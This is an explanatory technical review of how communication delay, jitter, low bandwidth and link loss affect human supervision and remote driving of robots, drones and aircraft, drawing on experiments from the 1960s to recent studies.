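# Communication delay and link loss in the supervision of remote autonomous vehicles

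## How is a remote machine supervised, and how does its link fail?

Drones, ground robots, undersea vehicles and planetary rovers work at a distance from the people responsible for them. A radio or satellite link carries commands to the machine and brings back video and other sensor readings. The supervisor therefore sees the machine's surroundings late, through a camera, and sometimes not at all. How much this matters depends on what the machine can do between messages and how the link has failed.

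This is urgent because some military planners expect machines to keep working through jamming (deliberate radio interference) with only occasional human contact. Mosaic warfare, a U.S. concept of many small units combined and recombined during an operation, depends on that expectation.

### From the joystick to the mission order

A ground robot may have to carry supplies to a position a few kilometres away. Ukraine is building such robots by converting its light military trucks so that people can drive them remotely through satellites in low Earth orbit, according to Amir (2026) in *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink*.

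The most direct way to get the robot down the track is teleoperation, in which an operator continuously controls the machine by hand from a distance, usually while watching its video. The operator sits at a control unit with a screen and a wheel or joystick. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, a glossary from the U.S. standards institute, distinguishes this from remote control, in which the operator watches the machine with the naked eye, as a hobbyist does with a model car. NIST's definition of teleoperation also includes continuously giving the machine one small goal after another.

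Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes from time to time while the machine carries out the steps itself. For example, the operator draws a route on a map, and the robot follows it and brakes for obstacles. The operator checks in now and then and may take over if a fallen tree blocks the way. The central technical feature, described in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), is that the computer "itself closes a control loop" through its own sensors and effectors. The fast cycle of sensing and steering runs on board and only goals and reports cross the link, which is why engineers use supervisory control when links are bad.

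The operator still depends on the link. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five jobs for a supervisor: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. The operator can plan before the robot leaves, but needs a working connection to monitor it and intervene.

Full autonomy is at the far end of the range. NIST defines it as accomplishing an assigned mission, "within a defined scope", without human intervention while adapting to conditions. The scope matters because a robot that can deliver supplies unaided along a mapped farm track may be unable to do so in a ruined town. Even on the farm track, a person still chooses the robot's mission.

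Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), in *Space Telerobotics*, treat human control as a sliding scale. Joystick driving is at one end, and the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which received a batch of commands each day, are well toward the other. A machine can also be at two points on the scale at once. For example, the supply robot may steer itself while its operator aims the camera by hand.

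A small difference in the level of automation can matter a great deal when contact fails. Chen and colleagues reproduce a ten-level ranking in which, at level five, the computer acts only if the human approves (management by consent), and at level six it acts unless the human objects within a set time (management by exception). The two feel much alike while the link is good. If the link fails, the human can neither approve nor object, so the level-five machine holds back and the level-six machine goes ahead.

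### Once around the control loop

When the operator drives by hand, each correction requires a full loop between robot and operator. The robot's camera captures an image, an encoder compresses it, and the network carries it to the control unit, where software buffers and decodes it and the screen shows it. The operator notices that the robot is drifting left, decides how to correct it, and turns the steering wheel. The control unit converts that movement into a command, the network carries the command back, and the robot's computer passes it to the motors that turn the robot's wheels. The camera then captures the result, and the loop repeats.

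Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, reduce this to two equations:

u(t) = π( I(t − τᵥ) )

x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t − τ꜀) )

Here I is the camera image, π is the driver, whether human or software, u is the command, and x is the state of the vehicle. The video delay is τᵥ and the command delay is τ꜀. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the two delays add: the vehicle's movement at time t depends on an image from time t − τᵥ − τ꜀.

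Khalil and Kwon tested this in simulation, with lane-keeping software driving at a target speed of 30 km/h. As they raised the one-way video delay from 150 to 225 milliseconds (ms), the share of routes the software completed fell from 100% to below 50%. Adding command delay made performance worse even when they held the video delay constant. The software was a simple controller that could not anticipate, so these results don't show at what delay a human driver would fail. A human driver's reaction time would also add a delay that the software did not have.

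On a real car, most of the delay may have little to do with the network. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, fixed gyroscopes to the remote steering wheel and to the car's own, put a light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen, and synchronised the lot by GPS. Over a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg the circuit took about 500 ms, leaving out the operator's reaction:

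| Step | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 ms |
| Preparing the video on the car | 39 ms |
| Video across the network | 15 ms |
| Processing the received video | 10.5 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Preparing the command | 10 ms |
| Command across the network | 10 ms |
| Processing the command on the car | 10 ms |
| Moving the car's steering | about 270 ms |

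The network accounts for about 25 ms of the roughly half-second total delay, or a twentieth. Switching from 4G to 5G cut the median delay by only 18 ms. At 30 km/h a vehicle covers about four metres in half a second, and on these figures a better camera and quicker steering would shorten that distance far more than a better mobile connection would.

The car stood still in a car park throughout the tests because cables tied it to the instruments, and a moving vehicle would have worse reception. The team calculated the two largest entries by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. They also calculated the 15 ms for video, dividing the size of an average compressed image by the observed data rate, so any waiting inside the network would have been counted as part of the camera's delay. Still, separate tests of a similar camera plugged straight into a computer gave at least 100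 ms, so the camera does seem to be slow.

### What a latency figure measures

The Luxembourg car has a latency of 193, 306 or 499 ms, depending on how latency is defined. The best short guide to the definitions is U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 02-2-546 Teleoperated Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Latency Measurements* (2017), which covers only ground robots. Video latency runs from an event in front of the robot's camera to its appearance on the operator's screen. Command-to-action latency runs from the operator's input to when the robot begins to carry it out. End-to-end latency runs from the input to when the operator sees the robot respond. The procedure uses "teleoperation latency" for video latency alone, and Provost and colleagues note that most existing measurement methods concentrate on video latency.

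The Army's method needs two synchronised clocks and a separate camera. Testers place one clock in view of the robot and the other beside the operator's screen. They film the screen and the nearby clock together, at four times the frame rate of the robot's video, and count the frames between a change on the clock and the same change on the screen. The frame count times the length of a frame gives the video latency. For the end-to-end figure they also film the operator's hand on the controls and count from the input to the visible response. They don't time command-to-action latency at all. They subtract:

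command-to-action latency = end-to-end latency − video latency

In the Army's example results, a laboratory robot took 305 ms end to end to rotate its gripper, of which 55 ms was command-to-action delay and the remaining 250 ms was video delay. The U.S. military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472G, allows 250 ms end to end for driving a ground robot and 100 ms for controlling a weapon. Neither limit covers rotating a gripper, but if the same video were used for driving, its delay alone would take up the full 250 ms.

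The example also shows how subtraction can mislead. The two gripper figures differ by exactly 250 ms at every range, both in the open and in dense foliage, so the testers apparently subtracted one fixed value for video delay. If so, they would have counted any extra video delay under the trees as command delay.

### The ways a link goes wrong

A constant delay is the simplest fault. Every message arrives late by the same amount, and the operator can learn the amount.

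Jitter, variation in the delay from one message to the next, prevents an operator from anticipating the delay. In early 2011, two U.S. Army engineers connected a ground robot to its control unit through two 3G phone networks, an experiment they describe in *The Effect of MTU Size on Internet-Controlled Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Valascho and Czerniak, 2017). The video took 409 ms on average to reach the operator, but within 90 seconds this one-way delay jumped 17 times to between 1,000 and 5,700 ms. Valascho and Czerniak point out that an operator who knows the delay is about a second can steer a second early, but this doesn't work when the delay keeps changing. The operator then has to use move-and-wait, a slow method of making a short move and stopping to see the result.

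Low bandwidth means the link carries fewer bits per second than the video needs. The Luxembourg car's average image took 15 ms to send. At a tenth of the data rate it would take 150 ms, while the camera produced a new image every 30 ms. The images would pile up unless the system sent fewer and coarser ones. Commands are far smaller than video, so an operator may well be able to steer a robot without seeing where it is going.

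A dropout is a brief gap in contact, while a total loss lasts until something changes, such as the robot moving or the jammer stopping. The two look the same in the first second, so designers have to choose how long the robot should wait without contact before it starts its lost-link behaviour, the routine for when contact ends. The choice is less delicate for a robot with high neglect tolerance, meaning one that performs acceptably for a long time without human attention.

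One of these faults can also cause another. Valascho and Czerniak suspected that their delay spikes began as dropouts. The robot stored video during each gap and sent it when contact returned, so old images queued ahead of new ones. After they reprogrammed it to send no video while the connection was down, the average one-way delay fell to 185 ms and the spikes shrank to between 400 and 1,900 ms, which supports their explanation but does not fully prove it. It is also common to reduce jitter by accepting a longer constant delay, since a receiver can hold images briefly and release them at an even pace.

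### What causes which fault

Distance adds a constant delay because radio waves take time to travel, but over a few kilometres of ground the delay is negligible. In the Army's example, the gripper took 305 ms in the laboratory and 307 ms at 800 metres in the open. Distance affects a ground radio mainly by weakening the signal. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance (Allman, Glover and Sanchez, 1999, *Enhancing TCP Over Satellite Channels using Standard Mechanisms*), so doubling the range leaves a quarter of the signal. As the signal weakens, bandwidth shrinks first, then dropouts begin, and eventually contact ends.

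Terrain blocks signals and scatters them, so that several copies arrive at different times. The link typically drops out while the robot passes behind a building, and is lost completely if the robot stops there. Milder obstruction adds delay. In the Army's example, at 600 metres, panning the robot's surveillance camera took 651 ms in the open and 720 ms in dense foliage.

When a network has too much traffic, messages wait in queues of varying length. This congestion causes varying delay (jitter) and low bandwidth for the operator, and some messages never arrive. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, treats every lost message as a sign of congestion and slows down. If a hill or a jammer corrupts a few messages, TCP can therefore slow transmission over a link that has spare capacity.

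Jamming can cause everything on the list except a longer signal path. Light interference corrupts messages, and resending them causes jitter and lowers bandwidth. Heavier interference causes dropouts and total loss. Networks normally repair damaged messages by sending spare bits with the data, but Allman and colleagues list military jamming among the problems that this cannot be expected to solve. Jamming also affects a limited area. Mukhina (2026), in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*, reports that Russia is fielding more jammers against Starlink and camouflaging them. The Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov suggests that each covers about 25 square kilometres. If that area is a circle, its radius is a little under three kilometres, and a supply robot could enter and leave it on a single trip.

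A link can also fail because the company or government behind the network restricts it, a cause that engineers' lists tend to leave out. According to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026), Ukraine's command reported on 14 October 2026 that drones with satellite terminals were losing their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to 60–80 km/h, which a truck can reach on a good road, and a day later it rose again. Several operations failed. Sources in the Western press attributed the restrictions to the Trump administration.

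### A delay budget for a satellite link

Distance causes serious delay when the link runs through a geostationary satellite. These satellites orbit about 35,800 km above the equator, matching the Earth's rotation so that they appear fixed in the sky. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a command takes 0.12 seconds to reach the satellite and another 0.12 to reach the vehicle. The video takes another 0.24 seconds to return. If both ends are directly below the satellite, which is the best case, one turn of the control loop therefore takes 0.48 seconds, plus any delay from cameras, computers and motors. For stations at the edge of the satellite's view, Allman and colleagues give 0.279 seconds each way, or 0.558 seconds for the loop.

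Without its 25 ms of phone network delay, the Luxembourg car has about 475 ms of delay of its own, so using this link would bring the total to roughly 0.95 seconds. At 30 km/h the car would travel about eight metres in that time, and farther while the operator reacted. Better equipment could not bring the delay within the 250 ms limit for driving, because the signal's journey alone takes nearly twice that long. Satellites in low orbits have much shorter delays. Allman and colleagues put the delay to a low satellite at several milliseconds when it is overhead and up to 80 ms when it is on the horizon, although that variation, and the switch from one satellite to the next, can cause jitter and lost messages.

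Delays on working links are often longer than the satellite path alone would cause, because the signal also has to cross ground networks between the control station and the satellite dish. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a typical one-way latency of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for aircraft flown beyond the horizon, a range that comes from a 2005 Dutch report. With a one-second delay each way, a pilot who moves the stick waits two seconds to see the aircraft respond.

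## How does delay affect a person driving or flying by remote control?

An operator who sees the result of every correction two seconds late can stop after each move until the picture catches up, which takes longer, or keep steering on old pictures, which is less accurate. Many experiments measure mainly time or mainly accuracy, which partly explains why their results differ on how much delay is too much.

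### The price of waiting

Sheridan and Ferrell ran one of the earliest experiments on delay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963). People used a simple remote gripper to reach for and grasp a small block. They could see the gripper clearly, but it responded to them with a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

A one-second delay added much more than one second to the time operators took to grasp a small block by remote control, according to *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a U.S. Army review of research on robot operators. Grasping the block takes several corrections, and the operators had to wait out the delay at each one.

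Most operators hit on move-and-wait without any prompting, as Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found in later experiments. Since they let the picture catch up after each blind move, the delay couldn't mislead them. It only cost time, and the amount is easy to estimate. Suppose a task takes T₀ seconds without delay, and that under delay the operator has to wait n times. Each wait lasts for the delay d plus the operator's reaction time r, so the total is approximately

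T = T₀ + n(r + d)

Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without delay, and with delay the operator has to wait 10 times. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a delay of 1 second, the task takes 20 + 10 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 32 seconds. With a delay of 3 seconds, it takes 52 seconds.

The formula can predict completion time only if n is known in advance. Ferrell found that n rises with the logarithm of the distance divided by the error the task allows, and he could predict completion times under delay from data he had collected without delay. A simple example shows where the logarithm comes from. If each blind move misses by a fifth of its length, an operator who starts a metre away is off by 20 cm after the first move, 4 cm after the second and 0.8 cm after the third. Getting within a centimetre therefore takes three moves, and making the allowed error five times smaller adds only one more.

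The same arithmetic applies to a vehicle. A supply robot driving at two metres per second needs 25 minutes to cover three kilometres. If its operator feels safe driving only three metres at a time, the robot stops about 1,000 times. Waiting 1.2 seconds at each stop adds another 20 minutes, and braking and restarting add more.

Ferrell's gripper could only slide in two directions and close, so his result might not hold for a more realistic machine. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested the effect of delay on a jointed arm that copied the operator's hand in every direction of movement and rotation. He created a delay of 3.5 seconds by threading one videotape through two recorders about 67 cm apart, so that the second recorder played back what the first had just recorded. In 360 trials, half of them with the delay, three students stacked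 blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg.

All three students adopted move-and-wait, though nobody had told them about it. Their completion times rose about tenfold. When Black plotted the times against the number of waits, the points fell close to a straight line, as the formula predicts, and each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds.

The factor of ten does not apply generally, because it depends on the length of the delay. If a task takes 5 seconds without delay, a tenfold increase adds 45 seconds, or about 12 waits of 3.7 seconds. With a one-second delay, the same 12 waits would bring the total to about 17 seconds, or 3.4 times the original. Black's finding about where the time went probably does carry over to other machines. Under delay, fine positioning at the end of the task took up a larger share of the total, and carrying the object took up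 a smaller one.

Black also noticed that the students had to hold the control arm still during each wait, and that breathing moved it enough to spoil a precise alignment. The formula doesn't account for this problem. A driver who can stop the robot and let go of the joystick doesn't have it.

### Steering on old pictures

Under shorter delays, operators tend to keep moving, but they risk correcting the same error twice. If the robot drifts 20 cm to the left, the driver steers right, but the screen still shows the drift for half a second, so the driver steers further right. When the picture catches up, the robot is too far to the right, and the driver overdoes the next correction as well.

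A textbook equation captures the essentials. Let x be the robot's distance from the middle of the track, and suppose that the driver steers back at a rate proportional to the distance on the screen:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ)

Here τ is the total delay, including the driver's reaction time, and k is the strength of the correction. The outcome depends on the product kτ. If kτ is below about 0.37 (1/e), the robot returns to the middle without overshooting. Between 0.37 and about 1.57 (π/2), it weaves from side to side but settles down. Above 1.57, the swings grow until the robot leaves the track.

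So a driver facing twice the delay can safely correct only half as strongly. Slowing down helps because a given turn of the wheel then moves the vehicle sideways less each second. This equation assumes that drivers only react. Real drivers can also anticipate, so they should do better than it predicts.

Chen, Haas and colleagues collected several findings on how short a delay can impair remote control. Frank and colleagues (1988) found that a 170 ms delay significantly worsened vehicle control in a simulated driving task. Warrick (1949) found that people tracked a target less well at 320 ms. Held and colleagues (1966) reported that at 300 ms operators no longer connected their own commands with the machine's response. But in a three-dimensional tracking task, Lane and colleagues (2002) found no loss of performance until the delay exceeded one second. Chen, Haas and colleagues place the general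 switch from continuous control to move-and-wait at roughly the same delay.

Delay can also make operators ill, especially if they wear a head-mounted display whose picture lags behind their head movements. In a 2001 experiment by Oving and Van Erp, several people who drove an armoured vehicle while wearing such displays had to drop out because of motion sickness. Oving and Van Erp suspected that delay contributed to the sickness but did not establish that it did.

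### Why no single threshold fits all tasks

Estimates of the delay at which performance starts to suffer range from 170 ms to more than a second. Averaging them or looking for the one correct experiment would be a mistake, because the threshold can vary by task even within a single study. In Lane and colleagues' study, participants tracked a target without loss up to a delay of one second, but took significantly longer to pull out and insert an object once the delay passed 500 ms.

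Precision explains much of this. MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had people move to targets under various delays. When they raised the delay from 8.3 to 225 ms, movement times grew by 64% and error rates by 214%. They fitted the results with a formula in which delay multiplies difficulty:

movement time = a + (b + c × delay) × difficulty

The constants a, b and c come from the data, and difficulty is the logarithm of the distance to the target relative to the target's size. Move-and-wait has the same structure, since a harder task needs more waits and each wait lasts the full delay. Even a substantial delay adds little time to an easy enough task.

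The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, tested how target size changes the effect of delay. Operators moved the end of a simulated robot arm to randomly placed targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm, matching both position and orientation, with ten trials per condition. Delay slowed operators most when the targets were small. For the 2 cm target, the mean time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds with 200 ms and 62 seconds with 800 ms.

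Both increases come to roughly six seconds for every additional 100 ms of delay. If the operators had simply waited out the delay after each move, that would mean about 60 waits for a single target. More likely they kept moving, overshot and had to come back, which fits the team's own description. The figures are rough because there were so few trials, and they come from an arm rather than a vehicle. Still, the increase is about thirty times the team's figure for a slow gripper in simple pick-and-place work, where every additional 100 ms of delay adds about 200 ms because the gripper has to open once and close once.

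A threshold also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people steered a simulated mobile robot along a route with a joystick while a cap of 32 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The delay between joystick and robot ranged from 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. The participants slowed down and strayed farther from the route as the delay grew. When each delay was compared with the next longer one, the first significant change in both speed and accuracy was between 200 and 300 ms.

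The brain recordings changed at shorter delays than performance did. Between 100 and 200 ms, activity in the theta and beta frequency bands rose at the front of the head, and alpha activity fell farther back. Earlier research links this pattern to greater mental workload. If that reading is right, the operators were already working harder at 200 ms to maintain their performance, and the robot's path alone would not show this extra effort.

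Chen, Wang and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that the operators had reached the limit of their mental resources, because brain activity did not change significantly between delays of 400 and 500 ms. With ten participants, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that nothing changed. The data are compatible with a further rise in frontal theta activity of up to 1.85 decibels between those delays, nearly as large as the clear rise of about 2.1 decibels between 100 and 200 ms. The paper also suggests 400 ms as a maximum allowable delay, which is odd because driving had already become slower and less accurate at 300 ms.

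The effect of delay also depends on whether the task lets people wait. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study concerned with remote surgery, people guided the tip of a robot arm through a course of small gates. When they could choose their own pace, they began to alternate between moving and pausing once the added delay passed 1.5 seconds, which took longer but preserved accuracy. When they had a 90-second limit and a beep to pace them from gate to gate, their errors kept rising as the delay increased beyond 1.5 seconds, and some didn't finish in time.

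The threshold in that study was 1.5 to 2.0 seconds, about ten times the 170 ms delay that disturbed the drivers in Frank and colleagues' simulator. But the video link already had a delay of roughly 250 to 500 ms before the researchers added any, so even the "zero delay" condition was slower than 170 ms. The study can therefore show where performance got worse for people already coping with a delay, but not where delay first began to matter.

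Practice also affects the results. Participants in the surgery study improved so much with repetition that, when the delays came in increasing order, average completion times were shorter at 2.0 and 2.5 seconds than at 1.5. Thirtyacre reports that Gorsich and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference between no delay and a 200 ms delay for trained people driving ground vehicles. An engineer who needs a delay limit for a particular robot would do better to test that robot at its working speed with trained operators than to use a number from these studies.

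### When the machine can't stop

A ground robot can stand still while its operator waits, but a fighter aircraft has to keep flying. Thirtyacre measured how delay affects pilots in simulated one-against-one dogfights, where both the aircraft and its target constantly change course.

The participants were 29 fighter pilots with current or recent flying experience, all qualified to lead a formation of four. Each flew 12 fights in a virtual-reality simulator against a software opponent set to expert level, for a total of 348 fights. Thirtyacre tested six delays, from 0 to 1.25 seconds in quarter-second steps, and each pilot flew one high-speed and one low-speed fight at each delay. The pilots did not know which delay they had, and Thirtyacre balanced the order of the delays so that practice would not favour any delay.

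High-speed fights began with the two aircraft 3.5 nautical miles apart, flying towards each other at 450 knots. Low-speed fights began with the aircraft side by side, 2,000 feet apart, at 250 knots. Near the end of each fight Thirtyacre calculated a combat score from the angles between the aircraft. A score of 1 means that the pilot is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and −1 means that the pilot is directly in front. Thirtyacre's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (2021), gives the average scores with no delay and at 1.25 seconds. Those at 1.0 second follow from the losses in the later article:

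| Delay | High-speed fights | Low-speed fights |
|---|---|---|
| None | .539 | .659 |
| 1.0 s | .342 | .308 |
| 1.25 s | .133 | .189 |

The thesis calls this "combat success", but the score measures position. It isn't the share of fights that the pilots won.

In the high-speed fights, more than half of the drop in score came with the last quarter-second of added delay. Scores at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 seconds did not differ significantly. Thirtyacre's explanation is that a pilot in a fast fight can hold a long turn in one plane and adjust only how hard the aircraft pulls, but in a slow fight must keep rolling the aircraft to new angles and may overshoot each time. This agrees with the robot-arm experiments, in which delay did more harm when the task required more corrections.

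The pilots made the kind of errors that the steering equation predicts. They rolled past the angle they wanted, and at longer delays they sometimes ended up turning in the opposite direction. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, they also had trouble controlling airspeed because the throttle and speed brakes responded late. Thirtyacre observed that they became absorbed in getting each manoeuvre to work and only occasionally went back to observing the opponent. The control delay had therefore impaired their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on and what would happen next, even though nothing was wrong with the picture.

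Scores were still positive at a delay of 1.25 seconds, but the simulated aircraft was much better than its opponent. Pilots pulled turns of up to 11 g, against a maximum of 7.3 g for the software, and used this advantage to escape from bad positions. Between evenly matched aircraft and pilots, scores would start near zero, and the same high-speed loss of .406 would put the remote pilot well on the defensive. Thirtyacre expects that the pilot would then usually lose the fight. Technique may matter a lot, however, since one pilot averaged .668 at the longest delay.

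Thirtyacre concludes that delays of up to 0.25 seconds are acceptable for manual flying in air combat, and that delays above 1.25 seconds are not. At 0.25 seconds, pilots often didn't notice the delay, and their scores were not significantly lower than with no delay. In preliminary tests at 1.5 seconds and above, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

These are round-trip figures, so they can be compared with the delays of real links. A geostationary satellite adds at least 0.48 seconds, which is already outside the acceptable range. The slowest typical satellite links have a two-second round trip, and the pilot could not fly this fight by hand with that much delay. A dogfight is an extreme case, but an aircraft cruising in a straight line needs few corrections, so its pilot could tolerate far more delay.

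### Does jitter do harm beyond its average?

Black, Thirtyacre, and Chen, Wang and colleagues all held the delay constant during each trial. The delay on real links often varies, as Valascho and Czerniak found with their phone networks. If spikes in the delay mattered only by raising the average, a varying delay would have the same effect as a constant delay equal to that average.

Under move-and-wait, the total waiting time is the sum of the individual waits, so for a given number of moves it depends only on the average wait, provided that the operator can tell when the new picture has arrived. For example, if the delay is 0.4 seconds on nine moves out of ten and 2 seconds on the tenth, the average is 0.56 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds added to each delay, the ten waits take 7.6 seconds.

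Now suppose the operator can't tell whether the picture is current. If the robot appears to be standing still, it may have stopped, or the screen may be showing an old image. To be safe, the operator must allow for the longest likely delay every time. Ten waits then take 22 seconds, almost three times as long as before, even though the average delay hasn't changed.

A changing delay also makes continuous steering harder. The driver can't anticipate the delay, and a style of steering that suits the usual delay may be dangerous during a spike. In the steering equation, a driver with a correction strength of k = 1 barely overshoots when the delay is 0.4 seconds. If the delay rises to 2 seconds and stays there, the same driver produces growing swings. Someone who knew only the average delay of 0.56 seconds would not have foreseen this.

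A small amount of experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In a task of grasping and placing objects, Watson and colleagues (1998) found that performance fell once the standard deviation of the delay exceeded 82 ms. Placing required more frequent looks at the result, which probably explains why it suffered more than grasping. Lane and colleagues suggested that a short but variable delay could be more harmful than a longer fixed one. In other studies in the Army review, operators oversteered and sent the same command repeatedly when they couldn't predict the delay. As of 2006, Chen, Haas and colleagues considered the effect of jitter on an operator's perception of the remote scene an open question.

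Participants in the surgery study made larger errors when the delays came in random order than they had earlier, when the delays increased step by step. Practice should have helped them in the later trials, so not knowing which delay to expect may have made them less accurate. However, the delay varied unpredictably between trials, and jitter within a trial could have a different effect.

The evidence is clearer for controls with force feedback, which push back against the operator's hand when the machine meets resistance. According to *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter, variable delays and lost data can easily destabilise such controls. A push that arrives at the wrong moment moves the operator's hand, which sends the machine a new command, and the machine and the control can end up driving each other back and forth.

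So a delay with jitter is probably more harmful than a constant delay of the same average length, at least when people steer continuously or can't tell how old the picture is. The results above don't show how much more harmful it is.

Designers have no firm basis for deciding how much constant delay to accept in exchange for less jitter. Replacing a delay that varies between 300 and 400 ms with a steady 400 ms seems worthwhile. Smoothing out an occasional two-second spike this way would be a mistake, because every image would then arrive two seconds late. A driver who had been steering comfortably with a 0.4-second delay would have to stop and wait, and ten waits would take 22 seconds even for an operator who knew exactly how old the picture was.

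## What does a poor or broken picture cost the operator?

In most of the delay experiments, operators saw a good picture late. On a low-bandwidth or damaged link, the picture may also be coarse, jerky or frozen. People can still do some tasks with very bad video, such as steering along a marked road, but the same video may hide a ditch or make a soldier look like a civilian.

### Dividing up the bandwidth

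The size of an uncompressed black-and-white video stream depends on three things: how many frames it has per second, how many pixels each frame has, and how many bits record the brightness of each pixel. Chen, Haas and colleagues take from Sheridan's later work the idea of treating these as a trade-off. Their product has to fit the bandwidth, so a designer must decide which of them the operator can best do without:

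frames per second × pixels per frame × bits per pixel = bits per second

A small 320 by 240 picture has 76,800 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, enough for 256 shades of grey, a stream of 8 frames per second (fps) needs 8 × 76,800 × 8 = 4,915,200 bits per second, or about 4.9 Mbit/s.

If interference halves the link's capacity, the operator can keep the resolution and drop from 8 fps to 4, or keep 8 fps and shrink the picture to about 226 by 170 pixels. A third option is to keep both the resolution and the frame rate but drop to four bits per pixel, which leaves only 16 shades of grey. That may be enough to show a road, but a shallow ditch could blend into the ground around it.

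A narrow field of view also makes driving harder. McGovern's *Experiences in Teleoperation of Land Vehicles* describes a fleet of remotely driven vehicles that Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government laboratory, ran in the 1980s. A driver steering a Jeep through a camera with a 40-degree view was uncomfortable turning corners. Two more cameras widened the view to 120 degrees and made driving much easier, but three cameras send three times as many bits. Spreading one camera's pixels across 120 degrees would need no extra bandwidth, but each object would be only about a third as many pixels wide.

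Compression reduces the data rate that video needs because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are usually much alike. A modern encoder occasionally sends a complete image, and in between it sends mostly the changes. In *Effects of Streaming Video Quality of Service on Spatial Comprehension*, Darken, Kempster and Peterson compressed a 320-by-240 recording to several data rates. At 78 kbit/s, the video still ran at 6.7 fps. Without compression, even greyscale video of that size and frame rate would need about 4.1 Mbit/s, 53 times as much.

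Compression saves fewer bits when the picture changes a lot from frame to frame. Video from a robot bouncing over rough ground therefore needs more bits than video from one on a smooth road, and the driver probably has a greater need for a good picture on rough ground.

Compression also adds delay. The Luxembourg car took 39 ms to prepare its video for sending, and on a slow link transmission can take far longer. Darken and colleagues' lowest setting was 20 kbit/s at 1.4 fps, or about 14,000 bits per frame. On a live link of that speed, each frame would take 0.7 seconds to arrive and would then stay on the screen for another 0.7 seconds.

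A low frame rate acts partly as a delay. At 2 fps each image stays on screen for half a second, which adds 250 ms to the average age of what the operator sees. At 16 fps the increase is about 30 ms.

### How many frames does steering need?

In *Variable Force and Visual Feedback Effects on Teleoperator Man/Machine Performance*, Massimino and Sheridan had six students use a remote arm to move a wooden block between slots eight inches apart. The slots left between a quarter of an inch and an inch to spare. The task took 2.56 seconds on average at 30 frames per second (fps), 4.48 seconds at 5 fps and 5.36 seconds at 3 fps.

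These times look somewhat like move-and-wait, with the gap between frames in place of the delay. Going from 30 to 5 fps lengthened each gap by 167 ms and the task by 1.92 seconds, about 11 times as much. Going from 30 to 3 fps lengthened each gap by 300 ms and the task by 2.8 seconds, about 9 times as much. The students may not have paused for each new picture, but they seem to have needed roughly ten of them per task.

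Force feedback made up for much of the performance lost at low frame rates. Students who could feel the block touch the slot were not significantly slower at 3 fps than students who had 30 fps but no force feedback. A driver using an ordinary control unit doesn't get this feedback.

Chen, Haas and colleagues credit a 1994 article by Massimino and Sheridan with the finding that remote handling becomes almost impossible below 3 frames per second (fps). In their conference paper, however, Massimino and Sheridan attribute this limit to an earlier experimenter, Ranadive. Their own students coped at 3 fps, the lowest rate they tested.

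Two further results in the Army review suggest that frame rates above about 10 fps add little. Richard and colleagues (1996) found that people tracked a target about as well at 14 fps as at 28, but did worse at 7 fps and below. McGovern (1991) found that people drove remote ground vehicles no worse at 7.5 fps than at 30.

A U.S. Army field test found that video at 8 fps hindered operators. In *The Effect of Bandwidth on Operator Control of an Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, French, Ghirardelli and Swoboda (2003) tested 22 soldiers with video at 2, 4, 8 and 16 fps. Sixteen sat in a trailer and used a joystick, voice commands or both to drive a real robot, a little over a metre long, around courses marked with tape on a grassy field. The other six only watched a recording of an expert's drive. The soldiers had to name targets and answer questions about the route.

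| Measure | Effect of frame rate |
|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | Longest at 2 fps; longer at 4 and 8 fps than at 16 |
| Mental workload, as rated by the soldiers | Higher at 2 fps than at 8 or 16 |
| Hitting the tape or stakes | No significant effect |
| Targets correctly identified | No significant effect |
| Answers to situation-awareness questions | No significant effect |

French and colleagues recommend at least 8 fps. Their abstract supports this by grouping 8 fps with 16 fps as the faster conditions, but their detailed results show that drivers took longer at 8 fps than at 16. Eight fps seems a reasonable minimum for avoiding serious trouble, though it still slows drivers somewhat.

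The soldiers probably avoided hitting the tape more often at 2 fps by slowing down. They had an empty field and could wait for the next picture before turning. A driver in a hurry can't do this. At 2 fps, a robot moving at two metres per second travels one metre between frames, and a truck at 30 km/h travels just over four. The truck's driver would need about 8 fps to reduce that distance to one metre. A minimum frame rate therefore makes sense only for a given speed.

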